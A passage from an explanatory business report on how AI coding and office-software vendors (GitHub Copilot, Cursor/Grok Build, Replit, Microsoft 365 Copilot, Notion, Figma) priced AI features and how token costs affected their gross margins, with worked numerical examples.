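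### How customers reacted

In the first days of June, many users were shocked at how quickly they used up their credits. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) describes posts from people who used a large part of their monthly allowance in a few hours, and some who used all of it in less than a day.

These posts describe exhausted allowances, which don't necessarily lead to large bills. An individual pays for overage only after setting a budget for it, so someone who ran out on the first day without one would have paid the usual subscription and lost access to the metered features. People whose credits ran out unexpectedly are also more likely to post than people whose credits lasted, so the posts can't show how many subscribers were affected.

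They do give a sense of what GitHub had been paying for. A Pro subscriber who uses $15 of credits a day, 20 days a month, consumes $300 of tokens a month at list prices. Before June, that person could have paid $10 a month for the same usage, at least until GitHub introduced the weekly limits.

Metered billing led some organisations to reconsider who should pay for Copilot. Washington University in St. Louis decided to deactivate all Copilot access under its enterprise licence on 1 July, according to its *GitHub cost model update* (2026). Anyone who still wanted Copilot had to apply and name a source of funding, even though nobody could know the cost in advance. The notice doesn't show how many people gave up Copilot as a result.

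On Microsoft's earnings call of 28 October 2026, chief executive Satya Nadella said that credit consumption from GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He also said that the number of Copilot customers consuming credits had grown by more than 75% over the quarter. That figure may include customers of Microsoft's other Copilot products, such as the assistant in its office software.

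The doubling is hard to interpret because the quarter ran from July to September and GitHub had introduced credits only in June. If Nadella was comparing it with the previous quarter, which had only one month of credits, consumption would have tripled even if monthly use hadn't changed. If he was comparing other periods, the doubling could mean rapid growth. Some of the consumption also came from the larger summer allowances, for which customers paid nothing extra. Neither of Nadella's figures gives Copilot's subscribers, revenue or gross margin, so they don't show whether the switch made the product more profitable.

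### Copilot without a seat

On the day of that call, GitHub announced a further change at its annual conference. Customers of GitHub Enterprise, its main product for large organisations, can now use every Copilot feature without a subscription, paying instead for the credits they use, according to Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*. For now, they have to arrange this through GitHub's sales team. Companies with Copilot Business or Enterprise seats can keep them.

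Without Copilot seats, there is apparently no allowance either, so the bill is *U*. If the credit rates are the same, no customer pays more than it would with seats, and those that left credits unused pay less. GitHub gives up its most profitable revenue, the payments for unused credits, in return for reaching every developer in the organisation.

Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, of whom 300 have a $19 Copilot seat and use an average of $12 of credits a month. The company pays $5,700 a month. Under the new arrangement it would pay $3,600, so GitHub would lose $2,100 in revenue. The other 700 developers would have to use $3 of credits each to make up the lost revenue, and $10 each to make up the lost gross profit at the 70-cent cost assumed earlier. If they used between $3 and $10 each, GitHub would report higher revenue from this customer but lower gross profit.

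Microsoft also sells prepaid plans, one for GitHub AI Credits alone and one that covers GitHub's other products too. Customers who prepay commit to some spending, which gives Microsoft some of the predictable income that seats used to provide.

At the same conference, GitHub launched Copilot Fusion, which chooses one or more models for each step of a coding task. Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, wrote that its strongest version came within two points of Claude Opus 5.5 Max on an index of coding agents at half the cost. Under the old $10 fee, GitHub would have kept all of that saving. If GitHub bases Fusion's credit charges on the list prices of the models it picks, most of the saving goes to the customer, and GitHub earns less on each task. Developers would have to run more tasks to make up the difference.

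## Cursor and Replit: flat plans on top of other firms' models

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can run some of Copilot's models in its own data centres and cover any losses on Copilot with profits from other products. Most start-ups that sell coding tools can do neither. Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, charged programmers $20 a month and paid OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for the models behind it. Replit, a website where people build and host software by telling an agent what they want, charged 25 cents for each coding task. AI was nearly the whole product at both companies, so they had little other revenue to cover a rise in its cost.

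### Five hundred requests for $20

Until June 2025, Cursor's $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month to outside models. A request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two, according to Cursor's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025). The fee worked out to 4 cents a request, or 8 cents for Sonnet. Subscribers who ran out could continue without limit at a slower speed, Dataconomy reports. The wait discouraged heavy use but didn't reduce the number of tokens each request needed.

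Like GitHub's premium requests, Cursor's limit accounted for a more expensive model but not for a longer task. Cursor said that most users' costs had stayed fairly steady, but that newer models could use more tokens on a request and the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. For example, if a simple Sonnet request cost Cursor 6 cents and a hard one 60 cents, a subscriber's 250 simple requests would cost it $15. If 50 of the 250 were hard, the total would be $42, but the subscriber would still pay $20.

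### A pool of model use, and an apology

On 16 June 2025, Cursor replaced the request limit with at least $20 of model use a month, measured at the suppliers' token prices. Cursor's *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes* explains that the company also removed its limits on how many tools an agent could use per request, because longer requests now used up more of the allowance. Subscribers got unlimited use of Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model. A new $200 plan, Ultra, offered 20 times as much use as Pro.

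Cursor estimated that $20 would cover about 225 typical requests to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 250 Sonnet requests under the old limit, so a typical subscriber's monthly allowance hardly changed. But a subscriber whose requests each cost ten times as much would now get about 22. Cursor also replaced the unlimited slow requests with Auto, which cost it less to provide because it could send those requests to an inexpensive model.

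Some users didn't understand the change until they received a bill. On 4 July, chief executive Michael Truell apologised, writing that the company's communication "was not clear enough and came as a surprise to many of you". Cursor (2025) offered full refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. It confirmed that Pro included unlimited code completions, unlimited Auto and $20 worth of usage of the most advanced models, and that subscribers could buy more "at cost".

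An annual subscriber complained in the *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing* forum thread that $20 of use was a poor substitute for 500 fast requests and unlimited slow ones. Cursor's *Pricing Megathread and Q&A* told annual customers they would keep the pricing they had bought until their term ended. If that included the old request limits, Cursor had to keep paying for these customers' long requests, in some cases for almost another year. Cursor's suppliers had made no similar promise about their prices or models.

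Like the reseller in the earlier example, Cursor earned no gross profit on extra use sold at cost, and its seat fee also went toward model use. If a Pro subscriber uses the full $20 allowance and buys $30 more, Cursor collects $50 and owes its suppliers $50 at list prices. It still has to pay for hosting, card fees, completions and Auto, so any gross profit has to come from unused allowances or supplier discounts. Ultra depended even more on these because it cost $200 and included twenty times Pro's allowance, or $400 of model use. GitHub's later Max plan had the same ratio of model use to price.

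Cursor was still selling seats with a usage allowance and charging for use beyond it when Gupta recorded its prices in September 2026.

### What is known of Cursor's gross margin

Cursor's gross margin was slightly positive for at least the first year, according to people close to the company cited in Ding's *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*. *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported from unnamed sources that it was negative overall by August 2025. The largest losses came from some individual subscribers who used far more than they paid for. Business customers, who paid for both seats and usage, were much more profitable.

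SaaStr cites an investment firm's estimate that in mid-2025 Cursor was paying Anthropic about $650 million a year on revenue of about $500 million, a gross margin of −30%. At those rates, Cursor would have lost $12.5 million a month before paying staff. But one of Dotan's sources said that Cursor was using up cash at a single-digit rate each month, presumably in millions of dollars. Advance payments from annual subscribers could explain part of the difference, but the estimate may also overstate the loss.

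The most precise figure is from The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*, which reported that Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026 and had only recently turned positive. At −23%, Cursor spent $24.60 on delivery for every $20 of revenue. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, also describes a slightly positive margin as of April 2026. SaaStr mentions another analysis that projected a rise from 74% to 85% by 2027, but the 74% starting point is hard to reconcile with The Information's figure.

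The loss in that quarter came months after Cursor stopped selling the request plan, so the new allowance alone did not restore the margin. Ultra's large allowance, unlimited Auto, free users and annual plans on the old terms could all have contributed to the loss, but the reports don't show how much each did.

Cursor lost money on paying individuals as well as on free users. The Decoder, citing Forbes, reports that consumer subscriptions had negative margins while business plans were profitable. Devtake, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives the same split in 2026.

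Sacra credits the improvement to Cursor's own model and to sending more requests to cheaper models. But it also says that large companies had grown to about 60% of revenue, which could have raised the overall margin by itself. Suppose gross margins stay at 20% for large companies and −30% for other customers. The overall margin would still rise from −15% to zero if large companies went from 30% to 60% of revenue.

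### Free users and the marketing budget

A firm can also raise its reported gross margin by classifying some of its computing costs as marketing. The Information writes that some start-ups, including Cursor, do this with part of their inference spending. Computing for free users is an obvious candidate, because a free plan attracts future customers much as an advertisement does. Asana, by contrast, included the cost of serving free users in its cost of revenue.

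The choice can decide whether a firm appears to make or lose money on delivery. Suppose a coding tool has $100 million of revenue and spends $85 million on serving paying customers, $25 million on free users' computing and $40 million on everything else:

| $ million | Free users in cost of revenue | Free users in marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | 110 | 85 |
| **Gross profit** | **−10** | **15** |
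| **Gross margin** | **−10%** | **15%** |
| Operating expenses | 40 | 65 |
| **Operating loss** | **50** | **50** |

The 15% fairly measures what this firm earns on customers who already pay, but it is a poor measure of the cost of growth if the firm needs many free users to gain each new subscriber. Investors would need both versions to compare the firm with Asana.

If Cursor's −23% gross margin left out computing costs booked as marketing, its full computing cost was higher than that margin implies. Its later positive margin was only slightly above zero, so it could turn negative again if Cursor moved computing costs equal to a few per cent of revenue back into cost of revenue.

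### What a supplier can change under a fixed fee

The seat of a reseller that pays by the token earns:

Gross profit per seat = fee − other delivery costs − (requests × tokens per request × price per token)

The reseller sets the fee, and the supplier sets the price per token. The number of tokens per request depends on the user's task and on how the model works. A supplier can therefore raise the reseller's costs without raising its own prices, by releasing a model that customers want and that uses more tokens per request.

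Suppose a $20 seat has $3 of other delivery costs and its user makes 150 requests a month:

| | Tokens per request | Price per million tokens | AI cost per seat | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20,000 | $4.00 | $12.00 | $5.00 | 25% |
| Supplier raises its price by 25% | 20,000 | $5.00 | $15.00 | $2.00 | 10% |
| New model, 20% cheaper per token, uses twice as many | 40,000 | $3.20 | $19.20 | −$2.20 | −11% |

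The price rise removes 60% of the gross profit. For the project-tracking vendor in the earlier example, which spends $5.85 on AI for each $30 seat, the same rise would remove about 8% of its gross profit.

TechCrunch's *High costs and thin margins threatening AI coding startups* explains that coding tools are under particular pressure to offer the newest and most expensive models rather than keep offering older ones, because AI labs keep making them better at programming. A person close to Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, told TechCrunch that its gross margins were "very negative". SaaStr describes a firm with $100 million in yearly subscriptions that was planning to spend another $6 million a year on inference to get ahead of competitors. Unless it raises prices or wins more customers, its gross margin will fall by six percentage points.

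Anthropic's introduction of new priority tiers of service may have raised Cursor's costs. According to SaaStr, Cursor's monthly bill from Amazon's cloud rose from $6.2 million to $12.6 million when the tiers were introduced. Sacra estimated that Cursor's revenue was doubling about every two months, but a month's growth at that rate would have raised the bill to only about $8.8 million. The new tiers could explain the rest of the increase, as could customers using more tokens each.

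### Composer, Cursor's own model

In October 2025, Cursor launched a coding model called Composer, partly to depend less on the large AI developers, according to Au Yeung (2025). The Decoder reports that the team had about 20 researchers and built on open-source work. Cursor still sold access to its suppliers' models but, according to SaaStr, Composer took over most of the volume at a fraction of what Anthropic charged.

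Composer did not immediately make Cursor's gross margin positive, although SaaStr presented it as the solution to the company's margin problem. The margin was −23% in a quarter when Composer was on sale throughout, and it turned positive only months later. Either Cursor needed time to move requests to Composer, or the most expensive requests kept going to outside models.

Because training is an operating expense, an in-house model can raise gross profit by more than it raises operating profit. Suppose a firm with $1 billion of revenue pays a model supplier $300 million a year and could run its own model for the same work for $100 million. Gross profit would rise by $200 million and gross margin by 20 points. If training costs $150 million a year, though, operating profit would rise by only $50 million.

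Having fewer customers doesn't make a model cheaper to train. A reseller with a $3 million supplier bill would save $2 million on the same terms, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that SaaStr estimates the project would cost. SaaStr suggests that smaller firms adapt an open model and use the most advanced models only for difficult requests.

### A supplier that also competes

Anthropic sells its models to Cursor and competes with it through its own coding tool, Claude Code. The Decoder reports that a subscriber to Claude Code's $200 plan may use up to $5,000 of computing a month. If that figure reflects list prices, that usage costs Anthropic less than $5,000, but a reseller that pays list prices would owe the full amount and would have to charge 25 times Anthropic's subscription price to break even on that customer.

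Few subscribers are likely to use that much, but those who would are the most likely to compare plans. Cursor could match the offer and lose money on them, or charge for their usage and risk losing them to Anthropic, its supplier. Anthropic earns revenue either way, because it sells tokens to Cursor if they stay and subscriptions to them if they leave.

A supplier can also refuse to sell. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). OpenAI said it was doing so because it distrusted companies run by Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, not because of price (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). Truell replied that OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic.

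That share may understate the potential harm, because a customer who uses an OpenAI model for one task in twenty might still switch to a tool that offers that model. Ehsan argues in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026) that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. OpenAI later extended the deadline without announcing a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

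### From Cursor to Grok Build

SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and was already one of Cursor's suppliers. In April 2026 SpaceX and Cursor announced a deal that gave Cursor access to xAI's computing capacity and SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June and completed it on 14 August. On 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

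In its announcement of the sale, Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's machines would let it offer more capable models at lower cost. Owning the machines avoids a supplier's markup, but the chips and electricity still cost money. SpaceX also leases computing to other companies, so if it has customers waiting, it gives up rent on every machine that serves Grok Build.

Outsiders can no longer see much of Cursor's finances. *Cursor更名Grok Build* (凤凰网, 2026), citing a SpaceX filing, says that Cursor added $608 million of revenue between the completion of the purchase and the end of September. That is a yearly rate of about $4.6 billion. The $608 million was 8% of the $7.6 billion of AI revenue that SpaceX reported for the quarter. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) explains that this total also included Grok and computing leases. Neither figure shows whether Cursor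 made a gross profit.

The renamed product gives users more ways to run up costs. 凤凰网 reports that its new window can run dozens or even hundreds of agents at once. At 54 cents each with caching, 100 runs of the research agent described earlier would cost $54, 2.7 times Pro's original monthly fee.

### Replit: charging for effort

Replit dealt with the same problem by replacing its flat 25-cent price per task with "effort-based pricing", under which a complex task can cost the customer as much as $2, according to SaaStr.

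Suppose 100 tasks consist of 80 simple ones that cost Replit 8 cents each, 15 medium ones at 40 cents and five hard ones at $1.60. Under effort pricing, Replit charges its cost plus 25%. Customers then discover that the agent can handle bigger jobs, so they replace ten of the simple tasks with hard ones.

| | AI cost | Revenue at 25 cents a task | Gross margin | Revenue with effort pricing | Gross margin |
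|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | $20.40 | $25.00 | 18% | $25.50 | 20% |
| After ten tasks become hard | $35.60 | $25.00 | −42% | $44.50 | 20% |

Effort pricing protects Replit's margin by raising the customer's bill by 75%. A better agent, which used to threaten that margin, now brings in more revenue. Customers no longer know what a task will cost before they request it.

Replit's real gross margin was −14% at the start of 2025 and reached 36% late in the year, according to SaaStr, which cites reported figures. SaaStr says the margin fluctuated wildly, so it may not have climbed steadily between those points, and attributes the swings to the cost of models for Replit's agent. Both figures cover the whole business, so a change in the number of free users, as well as the new prices, could have moved the margin.

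Replit also sells services that use little AI, such as website hosting. Its Core plan costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, and includes $25 of usage credits. Hosting the average customer's website costs Replit about $4. SaaStr's estimate of a roughly 80% margin on hosting is too high, because the fee also covers the credits. If a customer spends all the credits on the agent and Replit pays 80 cents for computing per dollar of credit, the agent costs Replit $20 and hosting $4. Replit then makes a gross profit of $1 a month on a monthly subscriber and loses $4 a month on an annual one.

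Hosting is more profitable once customers have used up their credits and pay separately for storage and traffic. They may keep paying for a website for years after the agent finishes it. Replit also takes a 10% fee when customers hire people through its marketplace, and these transactions require no inference.

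## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Notion: a higher price for every seat

Unlike Cursor and Replit, which sold little besides AI, Microsoft and Notion already charged by the seat for office software, so they could try to recover the cost of AI by raising that price. Microsoft sold AI as an optional paid add-on. Notion, whose product combines notes, tasks and databases, began the same way but moved AI into its more expensive plans in 2025, so whole teams paid for it. Both companies have since added metered charges for agents.

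### Microsoft's $30 add-on

Microsoft 365 is a subscription to programs such as Excel, Outlook and Teams. In 2023 Microsoft priced its AI assistant for those programs, Microsoft 365 Copilot, at $30 per user per month on top of the normal subscription, according to the technology site Thurrott. The site suggested that reported losses on GitHub's $10 Copilot had influenced the price. Competition may also have mattered, since Google planned to charge the same for its own office assistant.

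At the costs estimated earlier, $30 covers 1,200 questions a month at 2.5 cents each, or 60 every working day. Few office workers would ask that many. But the same $30 covers only 55 runs of the research agent at 54 cents each, or fewer than three a day. Microsoft could therefore earn a comfortable margin on chat but lose money on a user who hands work to agents. These estimates use Anthropic's list prices, and Microsoft probably pays less for models it runs itself.

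### How many seats pay for Copilot

Microsoft gave no count of paid Copilot seats until January 2026, when it reported 15 million among 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats, the ones it sells to organisations. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) put that at 3.33% of the base. The number doubled in the next six months:

| Date of report | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million seats |
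|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | 6.7% |

The April count comes from Directions on Microsoft (2026) and the July count from Microsoft's (2026) earnings call transcript. Because the base was growing by 6% a year, the true share in July was slightly lower than the table shows. Microsoft disclosed no new count in October, as Millward noted. It reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter, but much of that increase could have come from existing seats.

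*Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) reports that the January figure left out consumer subscribers and people using Copilot Chat through an ordinary Microsoft 365 subscription. Answering these users' questions also takes computing power, so some of Microsoft's AI costs always came from customers who had not bought the add-on.

Many customers also pay less than $30. Directions on Microsoft reported in April that discounts of 20 to 40% were common, which means a price of $18 to $24. With an average discount of 30%, 30 million seats would bring in $630 million a month instead of $900 million.

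Much of the growth came from very large orders. In July, Microsoft reported that NHS England was giving Copilot to 505,000 staff and that the bank HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats. When an employer buys Copilot for everyone, some workers will hardly use it. Microsoft earns the most on these little-used seats, but they may be getting rarer. Microsoft also said that new customers now took days instead of months to get over 80% of their users active each month, and that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year.

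### Copilot built in, and a meter for agents

Microsoft has since partly shifted from selling Copilot as an add-on to including it in its plans. In September 2026 Gupta found plans with Copilot included at $18 to $32 per user per month. The $18 price covers both the office programs and Copilot, and is less than Copilot alone originally cost. For large organisations, Microsoft launched a plan called E7, which combines Copilot with its E5 plan, identity software and tools for managing agents. By October it had sold millions of E7 seats.

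Higher prices per seat show up in Microsoft's accounts. In the quarter to June 2026, revenue from commercial Microsoft 365 subscriptions rose 16%, adjusted for an unusual comparison, while the number of seats rose 6%. Revenue per seat therefore grew about 9%. Microsoft credited its premium offerings, including Copilot, E5 and E7, but didn't say how much each contributed.

Microsoft now charges separately for the most demanding work. In July 2026 it began charging by usage for Cowork, a Copilot feature that carries out tasks with many steps. Chief executive Satya Nadella called the new model "per-seat-plus-consumption". In October he said the IT department typically pays for the subscription, while other departments pay for the agents they find worthwhile. Usage charges can therefore bring in money from departmental budgets that seat prices would not reach.

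Small businesses may start paying for usage without having decided to, because Microsoft set usage-based billing to be on by default from 1 December 2026 for Copilot Business, its version for organisations with up to 300 seats. Millward reports a default limit of 4,000 Copilot Credits per user per month, which the reseller managing the account can lower to zero. If a credit costs one cent, as GitHub's does, a firm with 100 seats could face up to $4,000 a month in usage charges under the default limit. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expects office customers to adopt metered pricing more slowly than programmers did.

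### What Microsoft's cloud margin can show

Microsoft publishes no gross margin for Copilot. The figure people usually cite is for Microsoft Cloud, which combines Microsoft 365 with Azure, the company's business of renting out computing. Hood gave these figures and causes on the July and October calls, the second of them recorded in *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026):

| Quarter ending | Cloud gross margin | Stated reasons for the fall from a year earlier | Stated offsets |
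|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 65% | Azure's larger share of sales, AI infrastructure, more product use | Efficiency gains |
| September 2026 | 66% | Azure's larger share of sales | Better margins on individual products, mainly in Azure |
| December 2026 (forecast) | about 65% | Azure's larger share of sales | Better margins on individual products |

The explanations for the decline included product use in July but not in October. If they are complete, the decline now comes more from what Microsoft sells than from how heavily customers use it.

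A shift in revenue toward a lower-margin product can reduce the overall margin even if no product becomes less profitable. In the quarter to September 2026, Azure brought in $33.17 billion of Microsoft's $63.9 billion in cloud revenue, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Azure's share was therefore 52%, up from about 46% a year earlier, based on the growth rates in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. If Azure's gross margin were 55% and the rest of the cloud's 78% in both years, this shift alone would lower the overall cloud margin from 67.5% to 66.1%.

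Copilot is also too small to noticeably change Microsoft's cloud gross margin. At the full price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $2.7 billion a quarter, less than 5% of the cloud revenue Microsoft reported for the quarter to June. Even if Copilot's gross margin fell by 20 points, the cloud margin would fall by less than one point. Azure's margin depends on what outside companies pay to run their own software and models.

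In the quarter to June 2026, gross margin "decreased slightly" in Productivity and Business Processes, the part of Microsoft that contained Microsoft 365, LinkedIn and the business software Dynamics 365. Hood linked the decrease to increased Copilot use. The division's revenue and gross profit both grew by 14%, so allowing for rounding, its gross margin fell by less than one percentage point. Its operating margin rose to 58%.

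This is the best evidence that Copilot use costs enough to affect Microsoft's accounts, and that the effect was small. It doesn't show the cost per seat, because LinkedIn and the older office programs make up most of the total and Microsoft was also making its systems more efficient. Microsoft said in July that its infrastructure could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year.

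Microsoft no longer reports even that figure, because in September 2026 it combined its office software and Azure into a single segment, Agents and Infra. In the quarter to September, the new segment's revenue rose 25% from a year earlier and its gross profit rose 20%, so its gross margin fell, but Azure's growth could explain much of the fall. Microsoft also now counts GitHub Copilot towards commercial Microsoft 365 revenue, which makes growth in revenue per seat harder to attribute to the office assistant.

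### Notion moves AI into its dearer plans

Notion originally sold its AI as a flat-priced add-on that a team could buy for only some of its members. In May 2025, it made the AI available only in the Business and Enterprise plans. According to Sacra's *Notion*, this forced whole teams to upgrade.

The change can raise a team's bill substantially. *Notion AI Credits* (Dubey, 2026) lists Notion's Plus plan at $10 per seat per month and Business at $20. A team of ten on Plus, with three people who also bought AI for $10 each, would have paid $130 a month before the change. To keep AI, the whole team would have to move to Business and pay $200, although seven members had not bought it. Notion would gain $70 a month in revenue, and AI costs would absorb all of that only if those seven people used an average of $10 of computing each.

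Sacra estimates that Notion's annual recurring revenue rose from $610 million at the end of 2025 to $865 million in July 2026. It attributes the growth partly to the move and partly to the new agents released in September 2025 and February 2026. These are an outside firm's estimates for a private company, and they can't separate teams that upgraded to keep their AI from teams that wanted the new agents.

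### Notion's ten points of margin

Notion's chief executive, Ivan Zhao, has given a rare figure for AI's effect on an established software firm's margin. According to *AI token costs are rising, not falling* (TBPN Digest, 2 September 2025), he said Notion's gross margin had fallen by 10 percentage points in two years, to 80%. It fell because Notion paid AI developers for the models behind its new features.

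A ten-point drop in gross margin takes $2 from the gross profit on a $20 seat. Notion's total gross profit may not have fallen, though. A firm whose margin drops from 90% to 80% needs 12.5% more revenue to make the same gross profit, and at the growth rates Sacra estimates, Notion would pass that within a few months. An 80% margin is also ordinary for a software firm, so AI had brought Notion's unusually high margin down to the normal range.

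Notion sold AI as an add-on for most of those two years, so charging separately did not prevent the fall in margin. At the time of the statement, Notion had included AI in the seat price for only a few months, and it had not yet released the agents that followed later in September 2025 and in February 2026. The margin could have moved either way since then.

Notion has apparently not published a newer figure, but it has changed how it charges. Just before the February release, Zhao discussed a new business model for AI in an interview with Sources, *Notion's next act*, and said that one agent at the finance company Ramp had answered 4,000 questions in a couple of weeks. At 2.5 cents each, those answers would cost $100, the monthly price of five Business seats. An agent that serves a whole company has no seat of its own, so under per-seat pricing Notion earns no extra revenue when the agent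 does more work.

Notion was charging for AI in credits on top of its seat plans by September 2026, when Gupta recorded its prices. In late November, Notion's website listed 1,500 Standard credits and 500 Select credits a month for each Business seat, with further credits at $10 per 1,000, according to Dubey, who writes for the maker of a rival wiki product. The website listed only a limited trial of AI for the cheaper plans.

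What a credit costs Notion is not public. If it is half a cent, and Notion spends $2 a seat on everything else, as its old 90% margin suggests, a $20 Business seat earns:

| Credits used | AI cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $18 | 90% |
| 400 | $2 | $16 | 80% |
| All 2,000 | $10 | $8 | 40% |

On these assumptions, Notion keeps an 80% margin if the average member uses a fifth of the allowance. The allowance also keeps the margin on a heavy user from falling below 40%, whereas unlimited AI could have produced a loss.

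Credits make customers care how many tokens Notion's software uses. In late November 2026, Tom's Guide's *Notion confirms it'll make AI token usage 'more efficient' following community feedback* reported that Notion had promised to use tokens more efficiently. If the same task then uses fewer credits, the customer gets the saving, as with GitHub's credits.

### Add-on against inclusion

The seat model from earlier can be used to compare the two prices. Of the invented vendor's 100 seats, 70 have light users who each cost 50 cents a month in AI, 25 have medium users who each cost $6 and five have heavy users who each cost $80. The vendor could sell AI as a $30 add-on, or include it and raise the price of every seat by $10. Because of adverse selection, heavy users are the most likely to buy an add-on, so the example assumes that all five buy it, along with ten medium users and five light ones.

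| Per month | $30 add-on | $10 more on every seat |
|---|---|---|
| Seats paying for AI | 20 | 100 |
| Added revenue | $600 | $1,000 |
| AI cost | $462.50 | $585 |
| **Added gross profit** | **$137.50** | **$415** |
| Average AI cost per paying seat | $23.13 | $5.85 |
| Gross margin on the whole product | 70% | 70% |

The add-on keeps the total AI cost down because 80 seats don't use AI, but its buyers cost four times as much to serve as the average user. The product's gross margin falls from 80% to 70% under either pricing option, though including AI in every seat earns three times as much extra gross profit as the add-on.

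The vendor breaks even on the add-on at $23.13, or 23% below the list price. At a 30% discount, it would lose $42.50 a month on the 20 buyers. But if a customer bought the add-on for all 100 seats, the average cost would fall to $5.85 a seat, and the vendor could give a 40% discount and still make $12.15 a seat. Microsoft may therefore be able to afford its discounts if they go mainly to employers that buy for everyone, whereas the same discount for a small group of enthusiasts could lose money.

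Including AI in every seat covers its cost only while the average user costs less than the $10 price increase. If every light user became a medium one, the average cost would rise to $9.70 and use up nearly all the extra revenue. If 11 of the 100 users were heavy instead of five, with the others in the same proportions, it would reach $10.53, more than the increase. The vendor also loses $33.50 of gross profit when a light user cancels, so if 13 of the 70 light users left, it would earn less than before it added AI. The add-on carries little risk of such cancellations because people who don't want AI pay the same price as before.

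If the vendor metered heavy use, including at most $10 of AI in each seat and reselling anything beyond that at cost, the average AI cost covered by the seat price would fall to $5.63 for the add-on's buyers and $2.35 across all seats. Either price would then be more than four times the AI cost it had to cover, and the vendor could choose between them based on how many customers would pay for AI separately.

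## Figma: AI credits and a falling gross margin

Figma sells a web-based tool that teams use to design apps and websites together, and it charges by the seat. Like the metered vendor in the last example, it includes some AI use in each seat and charges for any use beyond that. Unlike Notion, Figma publishes its accounts, because it listed its shares in the summer of 2025. Its revenue that year was $1.056 billion, small enough that an extra few million dollars a month of AI computing would be visible in its accounts.

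### Credits in every seat

Most of the AI use at Figma has come from Figma Make, which turns a written description into a working prototype or web application. Make and the more advanced image-editing features use AI credits, and every seat includes a credit allowance. Figma did not enforce the allowance until 18 March 2026, so before then users could exceed it at the company's expense.

A customer that needs more credits can buy an add-on subscription for a set quantity or turn on pay-as-you-go billing. Large companies tend to commit to a quantity in advance. One technology company bought an add-on covering more than 25,000 seats, according to Figma's transcript of its August earnings call (Figma, 2026). That month Figma began letting administrators set limits for individual users, a control that GitHub's customers already had.

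Figma doesn't charge for the use of products in beta, the trial period before full release, and absorbs the computing costs. In August the free products included an agent that carries out design tasks, an animation tool and a version of Make that works on a customer's own code. By the end of July, over half of the customers paying more than $10,000 a year were using the agent every week.

### Seven quarters of accounts

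No customers were using AI credits in early 2025, so the first quarter of that year is a reasonable starting point. The cost and margin figures below are Figma's unaudited adjusted figures, which exclude share-based pay and some acquisition costs. They come mainly from the results Figma published in August 2026. The costs for the two third quarters are approximations calculated from the revenue and margins in Quartr's *Figma (FIG) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025) and Jadeja's *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI* (2026).

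| Quarter | Revenue, $ million | Cost of revenue, $ million | Gross profit, $ million | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 228.2 | 19.4 | 208.8 | 91.5% |
| Q2 2025 | 249.6 | 25.7 | 224.0 | 89.7% |
| Q3 2025 | 274.2 | about 38 | about 236 | 86% |
| Q4 2025 | 303.8 | about 42 | 262 | 86% |
| Q1 2026 | 333.4 | 58.9 | 274.6 | 82.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 370.1 | 56.1 | 314.0 | 84.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 391.4 | about 70 | about 321 | 82% |

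The adjustment matters most in the third quarter of 2025, when Figma's stock-market listing triggered a large charge for employees' shares. Without the adjustment, gross margin was 69%, and attributing that low figure to AI would greatly overstate AI's cost.

Figma's cost of revenue roughly doubled between the first and third quarters of 2025, while its revenue rose by 20%. Fortune (2026) attributed that year's fall in gross margin to the cost of running AI. The margin held steady in the fourth quarter, even though the number of weekly Make users grew by over 70%. Figma attributed the steady margin to infrastructure improvements that reduced the cost of serving each user.

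Costs then rose by about 40% in one quarter. In its May remarks to investors, Figma said this was because more people were using the AI features and they were using more capable models. Usage limits were in force for only the last two weeks of that quarter, so Figma was paying for unlimited use for most of it.

The margin recovered to 84.8% in the second quarter of 2026, which Figma attributed to its first full quarter of charging for credits. The cost of revenue also fell by $2.8 million, from $58.9 million. Without that drop, revenue growth would have raised the margin to only 84.1%. The other 0.7 points came from lower costs, and selling credits doesn't directly lower costs. The new limits may have stopped some people from using AI heavily at Figma's expense, or Figma may have sent more requests to cheaper models.

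### One year's change in dollars and in points

The second quarter of 2026 can be compared with the same quarter a year earlier:

| $ million | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 249.6 | 370.1 | +48% |
| Cost of revenue | 25.7 | 56.1 | +118% |
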